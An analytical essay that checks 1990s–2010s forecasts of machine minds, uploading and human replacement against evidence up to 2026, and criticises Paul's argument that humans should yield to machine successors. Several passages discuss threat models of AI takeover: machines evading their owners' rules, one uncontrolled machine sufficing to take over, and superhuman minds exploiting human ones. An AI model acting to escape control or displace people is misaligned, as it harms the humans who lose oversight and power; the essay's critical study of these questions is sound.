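Paul and Cox expected computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology to produce machine minds together. Nearly all the progress so far has come from computing. Neuroscience deserves some credit for the starting point, since neural networks take their basic idea from neurons and early image-recognition networks borrowed from studies of the visual cortex. But engineers got from there to language models by training larger networks on more data, not by finding out how the brain handles language. Nanotechnology deserves less credit. Chipmakers now build structures a few dozen nanometres across, but they do it by refining a printing process, not by assembling molecules one at a time.

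Kurzweil's brain scans also proved unnecessary for AI, but uploading does need brain science, which is still far behind. In 2024 an international team published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram is only a start, since it doesn't record how strongly each connection acts or how the connections change as the animal learns. Nobody has copied the mind of a person or any other mammal into a computer, and so far nothing supports Paul's expectation that uploading would come fairly soon.

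Robots have fallen behind Moravec's schedule. He expected them to master animal skills first and human reasoning last, but AI reached research mathematics while robots still struggled with housework. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but driving is their only skill. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the machine through chores it had not learned.

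This is a problem for Moravec, who expected robots with brain-equivalent computers to have every such skill. Since 2025, Nvidia has sold a computer for robots that does about 10¹⁵ very low-precision operations per second, ten times his figure for the brain. Either that figure was too low or computing power was not the limit he thought it was. Moving a body may be harder to learn from data, because the web has plenty of text but few records of what a hand feels when it picks up a cup.

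### The sceptics

Shermer wrote in January 2012 that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence". He pointed to a roundworm whose nervous system had been mapped completely. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had said scientists still did not understand at all how it "thinks", so Shermer saw little hope of reproducing a human mind billions of times more complex.

Shermer was right about brain science but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because his argument works only if engineers must understand a mind before they can build one. Later in 2012, a neural network trained on labelled photographs won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, without anyone first having to explain human vision. His forecast of "centuries" can't be strictly refuted until human-level AI exists, but it looks like the worst of the forecasts. He also joked that the Singularity is ten years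 away "and always will be", which fairly described the field's record in 2012 but was a poor reason to expect that record to continue.

Walsh's scepticism is narrower and has held up better. He expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, and doubted only that it would then improve itself at a runaway pace. One of his arguments is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how you learn. In 2016 he could write that deep learning had made machines better at recognising speech without making them any better at designing learning algorithms.

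He also expected diminishing returns. If each generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before, with gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the system never becomes more than twice as capable as it was at the start.

The evidence from 2026 counts against both arguments, though not decisively. OpenAI's researchers told the company that an AI tool had helped produce key ideas for training one of its latest models. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

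Returns have not obviously diminished either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. But this finding is open to Walsh's warning that growth in intelligence depends entirely on the scale used to measure it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats self-improvement as a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which speeds up research and produces better models. Faster progress becomes runaway progress only if this loop keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of computers. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop the loop at once. But a shortage could still slow it later, and some of the recent acceleration came from new training methods that happened to work well. He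 considers runaway progress more likely than before but far from inevitable, so Walsh's main conclusion holds for now.

### The dates for machine intelligence

Moravec's early dates were wrong. Machines did not reach human equivalence in the 1980s and were not truly smart by 2010. His later date of 2040 for a human-level robot is still open. Machines now look likely to match human intellect before then, so the date probably depends on progress with the robot's body.

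In March 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which could pass professional exams but could not be trusted with a day's programming. If "the means" included working methods as well as fast computers, his forecast was somewhat too early. His wider window runs to 2030, so it is too soon to call that a miss.

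Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks far better than his hardware forecast did. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in autumn 2028. Allowing for the ninefold gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's daily work delays this by about eleven months, to autumn 2029. The agreement is partly luck, since the estimate covers only computer work and assumes three more years of the same growth. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a similar date, March 2028, as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, but a company's target is weak evidence of what it will achieve.

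Paul and Cox have the most time left, since their forecast can't fail before 2056. By 2026 machines already did a noticeable share of demanding intellectual work, though nowhere near most of it. Even if progress stopped for twenty years, a decade would remain before the stricter deadline. Their date was the safest of the four partly because it was the vaguest, and they get little credit for the mechanism. But a reader who took their timing seriously in 1996 would have been much better prepared for 2026 than one who believed Shermer in 2012.

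## What Paul said would happen to humans

In 1996 Paul and Cox predicted that machines would replace humans, and presented this as good news. The political scientist Charles Rubin quoted and criticised them in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003). In one passage he quotes, they write that "a better and more competitive organism" will crowd humans out of their niche on Earth, but that this will end only humanity's "physical existence as a biological life form". They wanted to leave biology behind because, as they put it, "First we suffer, then we die."

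The hopeful part of the forecast depends entirely on uploading. People crowded out by machines would lose only their bodies if they could move into machines themselves, but otherwise they would end up powerless or dead. Paul and Cox expected the same advances to produce both thinking machines and uploading, but by 2026 AI was doing research mathematics and nobody had copied the mind of any mammal. Machines may therefore outthink people long before anyone can upload. Paul could answer that superhuman machines would soon finish the neuroscience needed for uploading, but people would then be relying on those machines to do the work.

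### The essays of 2010 and 2015

Paul returned to the subject in two short essays for Edge, a website that asked scientists and writers a question each year until 2018. He wrote both without Cox, and neither gives a date for machine minds.

In his answer to the 2010 question, which was about the internet, Paul said the internet might be only the prelude to a bigger revolution, since people would stop dominating digital communication "if and when" cyberminds began to use it. He answered "Hell if I know" to his own question about how such minds would think when linked together.

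In 2015 Paul was readier to commit himself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Conscious minds obey the laws of physics and can run on something other than brain tissue.
2. People can therefore build conscious machines, which will become more intelligent than humans.
3. Species come and go, so there is no prior reason to give humans exceptional protection, particularly if their successors are conscious.
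4. The technology will become so common that making a thinking machine won't be very hard.
5. Many people will want to create cyberminds or become them, so laws against them will be "futile".
6. Humans will have to upload or become "uselessly obsolete".

He also reassured readers that machines won't enslave people, because people are too inefficient to be worth exploiting, and that the biosphere could recover once intelligence no longer needs billions of human bodies. This seems to be the last thing he published about AI.

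Paul acknowledges that he is assuming the first two steps, and Penrose's objection to them applies here as it did to the book. Only one of the other steps, the one about species turnover, concerns whether replacement would be good. Paul thought people's opinions on that probably didn't matter much, because humanity "is not really in charge of the situation". But if people can still prevent or shape the outcome, their opinions matter a great deal.

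### Would replacement be good?

Paul is right that species come and go, but that doesn't make extinction good. The dinosaurs he studies, apart from the birds, died out after an asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago. Although their extinction made room for mammals, nobody concludes that we should let the next asteroid hit.

Rubin (2009), in *Human Dignity and the Future of Man*, discusses the general form of this objection, that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". He is writing about transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and he doesn't mention Paul. He thinks they have a kind of answer, that the universe had no purpose until intelligent beings appeared, and that those beings give it one by redesigning nature. Rubin himself objects that change is progress only if it brings us closer to some goal, and that transhumanists can't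 say what theirs is. This is awkward for Paul, who admitted in 2010 that he had no idea how the successors would think.

Paul also applies the turnover argument selectively. He counts the "grave damage" humans do to the planet against them and welcomes the recovery of the biosphere. But if turnover is a reason not to protect humans, it is equally a reason not to protect the species they are wiping out.

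Paul's best reply is that he only denied humans a special exemption, and that his positive case rests on suffering. He estimates that disease has killed about half of the roughly 100 billion children ever born. Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* adds a moral premise that Paul's essay lacks. It attributes child abuse and rape to evolved human psychology, doubts that education can cure them, and proposes better-behaved successors.

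I find neither version enough to justify replacement.

Medicine and sanitation have already cut the share of children who die before the age of five to about 4%, without replacing humans. The argument that machines should succeed us because they would behave better holds only if they do behave better, which greater intelligence doesn't guarantee. According to The New Atlantis, Kurzweil himself expects roughly half the machine world's computing power to go to security, which suggests a good deal of conflict.

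Paul's condition that the successors be conscious also matters, because if they aren't, replacement would leave a world in which nobody enjoys anything. The biologist Richard Dawkins has asked what more it could take to convince people that today's AI is conscious. The NESS, a sceptics' website, replies that convincing answers aren't enough, because we also need to know something about the process that produces them. People could let machines replace them without ever learning whether the machines are conscious.

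By 2023 others were using the same idea as a warning. In an open letter quoted in Skeptic, they asked whether people should build minds that might "obsolete and replace us".

### Could anyone stop it?

Paul's main evidence that nobody could stop people from building superhuman machine minds is his comparison with aircraft, which hobbyists now build at home. He adds that schoolchildren experiment with DNA, whose structure nobody understood until shortly before he was born.

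Both examples show that technologies spread, but not that people lose control of them. Governments license pilots, inspect aircraft and close airspace. Schoolchildren can extract DNA from a strawberry, but only two laboratories are allowed to keep the smallpox virus. Paul could answer that aircraft don't think, and that a machine cleverer than its owners might evade their rules. That may be true, but his argument would then depend on the machine's intelligence, not on the history of flight.

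Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gives a better reason for doubting that bans would work. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample, since they also bring an advantage, yet only nine countries have them after eighty years. But anyone can copy software without the rare materials that bombs need. And limiting superhuman machines to nine owners would give little protection if a single uncontrolled machine is enough to take over.

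Paul also concluded that discussing the matter was nearly useless, because either the technology would never work or it would work and the machines would take over "whether we like it or not". This leaves out the possibilities that the machines work but stay under control, or that they take over on terms people helped to set. Vinge hoped for the second. He thought the Singularity was unavoidable if it was possible, but he compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start in one direction or another.

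In Noema's *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, objects to talk of superintelligence as inevitable. People who accept that superintelligence is inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built", he writes in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*. His point explains how a false belief in inevitability could become self-fulfilling, though it doesn't show that anyone can stop the technology.

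So far AI has spread much as Paul expected. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. In January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. But a hobbyist still can't build such a model the way one might build an aeroplane in a garage, because only a company with a great deal of computing power can train one. The leading companies' unreleased models are also more advanced than the open-weight ones.

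Paul's claims about law have held up less well. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, which made large models harder to train there. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The company took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy controls. A government can therefore take a leading AI product off its own market, at least for a few weeks. Recalling an open-weight model that people worldwide had already downloaded would be much harder.

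According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. None of these laws bans building a superhuman machine, so they don't test Paul's claim that such a ban would fail.

### Would an uploaded person survive?

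Paul advises humans to move into "rapidly improving cyberbrains". This helps them only if the mind in the machine is the same person and not a copy who remembers being them.

Moravec gave the standard defence, quoted in The New Atlantis, that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." After all, bodies change a great deal over a lifetime, and people still regard themselves as the same person.

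But a pattern can exist twice. If a machine scanned someone's brain without harming it and started up a perfect copy, the original person would still be there and would still die. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) proposes something similar, in which one copy of a person stays on Earth, altered to prefer staying, while a bolder copy leaves for space. The two would have different wishes and futures, so it is hard to see how both could be the one person who agreed to the procedure.

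Paul's best reply to the problem of duplicates is gradual replacement. If surgeons swapped a brain for artificial parts one small piece at a time, and the patient stayed awake and noticed nothing, there would be no moment at which the person died and no original left over. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't satisfy critics who think the body matters in itself. Lorrimar, for example, questions in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition* whether a mind can be separated from the body in this way.

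It also fails to deal with what happens afterwards. Rubin argued in 2003 that a machine "I" that thinks far faster and never forgets would be about as close to its human original as an adult is to the baby in an old photograph. Moravec conceded much of this, writing that immortals "must die bit by bit" to keep up with their competitors. Paul wants people to upload so that they can keep up, but an upload that improves fast enough to compete may soon have little to do with the person who wanted to live for ever. If it stayed the same, it would remain that person but become obsolete.

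### Does obsolete mean extinct?

Being worse than machines at something threatens people's survival only if they also lose their income, their legal rights or their political power. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, and people still play chess.

Moravec's 1994 essay describes how they might keep all three. Robots would do the work, governments would tax the robot companies, and voters would lower the pension age "towards birth" until nearly everybody lived on the proceeds. Engineers would build the law into the robots' characters, and the robots would have no vote. Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up their legal status as a human and leave Earth, but would receive a payment to get started in space.

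The weak point is whether people could keep control of machines much cleverer than themselves. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the unrestricted, more dangerous machines. Moravec didn't expect the retirement to last for ever. Platt reports in *Superhumanism* (1995) that Moravec expected the robots in space eventually to absorb the Earth and preserve humanity as a detailed simulation, and that he considered this desirable.

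Vinge was gloomier. He named physical extinction as one possibility and thought it might not be the worst, since superhuman minds could use human-level ones as components. That undermines Paul's assurance that humans would be too inefficient to enslave. Human bodies may well be too slow and expensive to exploit, but an uploaded mind needs no food or sleep, and its owner could copy it a million times.

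Even if machines had no reason to enslave humans, being useless would give humans little protection. After tractors and cars replaced horses and mules in America, the animals' combined number fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. People, unlike horses, can vote and own property, so Moravec's legal arrangements matter much more than Paul's point about efficiency.

In Kurzweil's forecast, people merge with machines step by step, so they have no separate successor to compete with. But Rubin notes that Kurzweil also said those who choose enhancement will inherit the Earth as those who refuse it die off.

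Paul never explained what would happen to people who refused to upload, though his hope for the biosphere depends on most human bodies disappearing. Machines also need energy, materials and land, and he gave no reason why a growing machine civilisation would use less of them than people do. Moravec did see this problem, and proposed high taxes to push large and dangerous facilities off the Earth.

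The job market has so far shown little sign that people are becoming obsolete. Vinge expected "true technological unemployment" as the Singularity approached, but US unemployment stayed below 5% in the three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The unemployment rate is a rough measure. It leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and counts those who had to take a worse job as employed. It may also lag, since companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so machines could overtake people at most intellectual work well before the rate reflects it.
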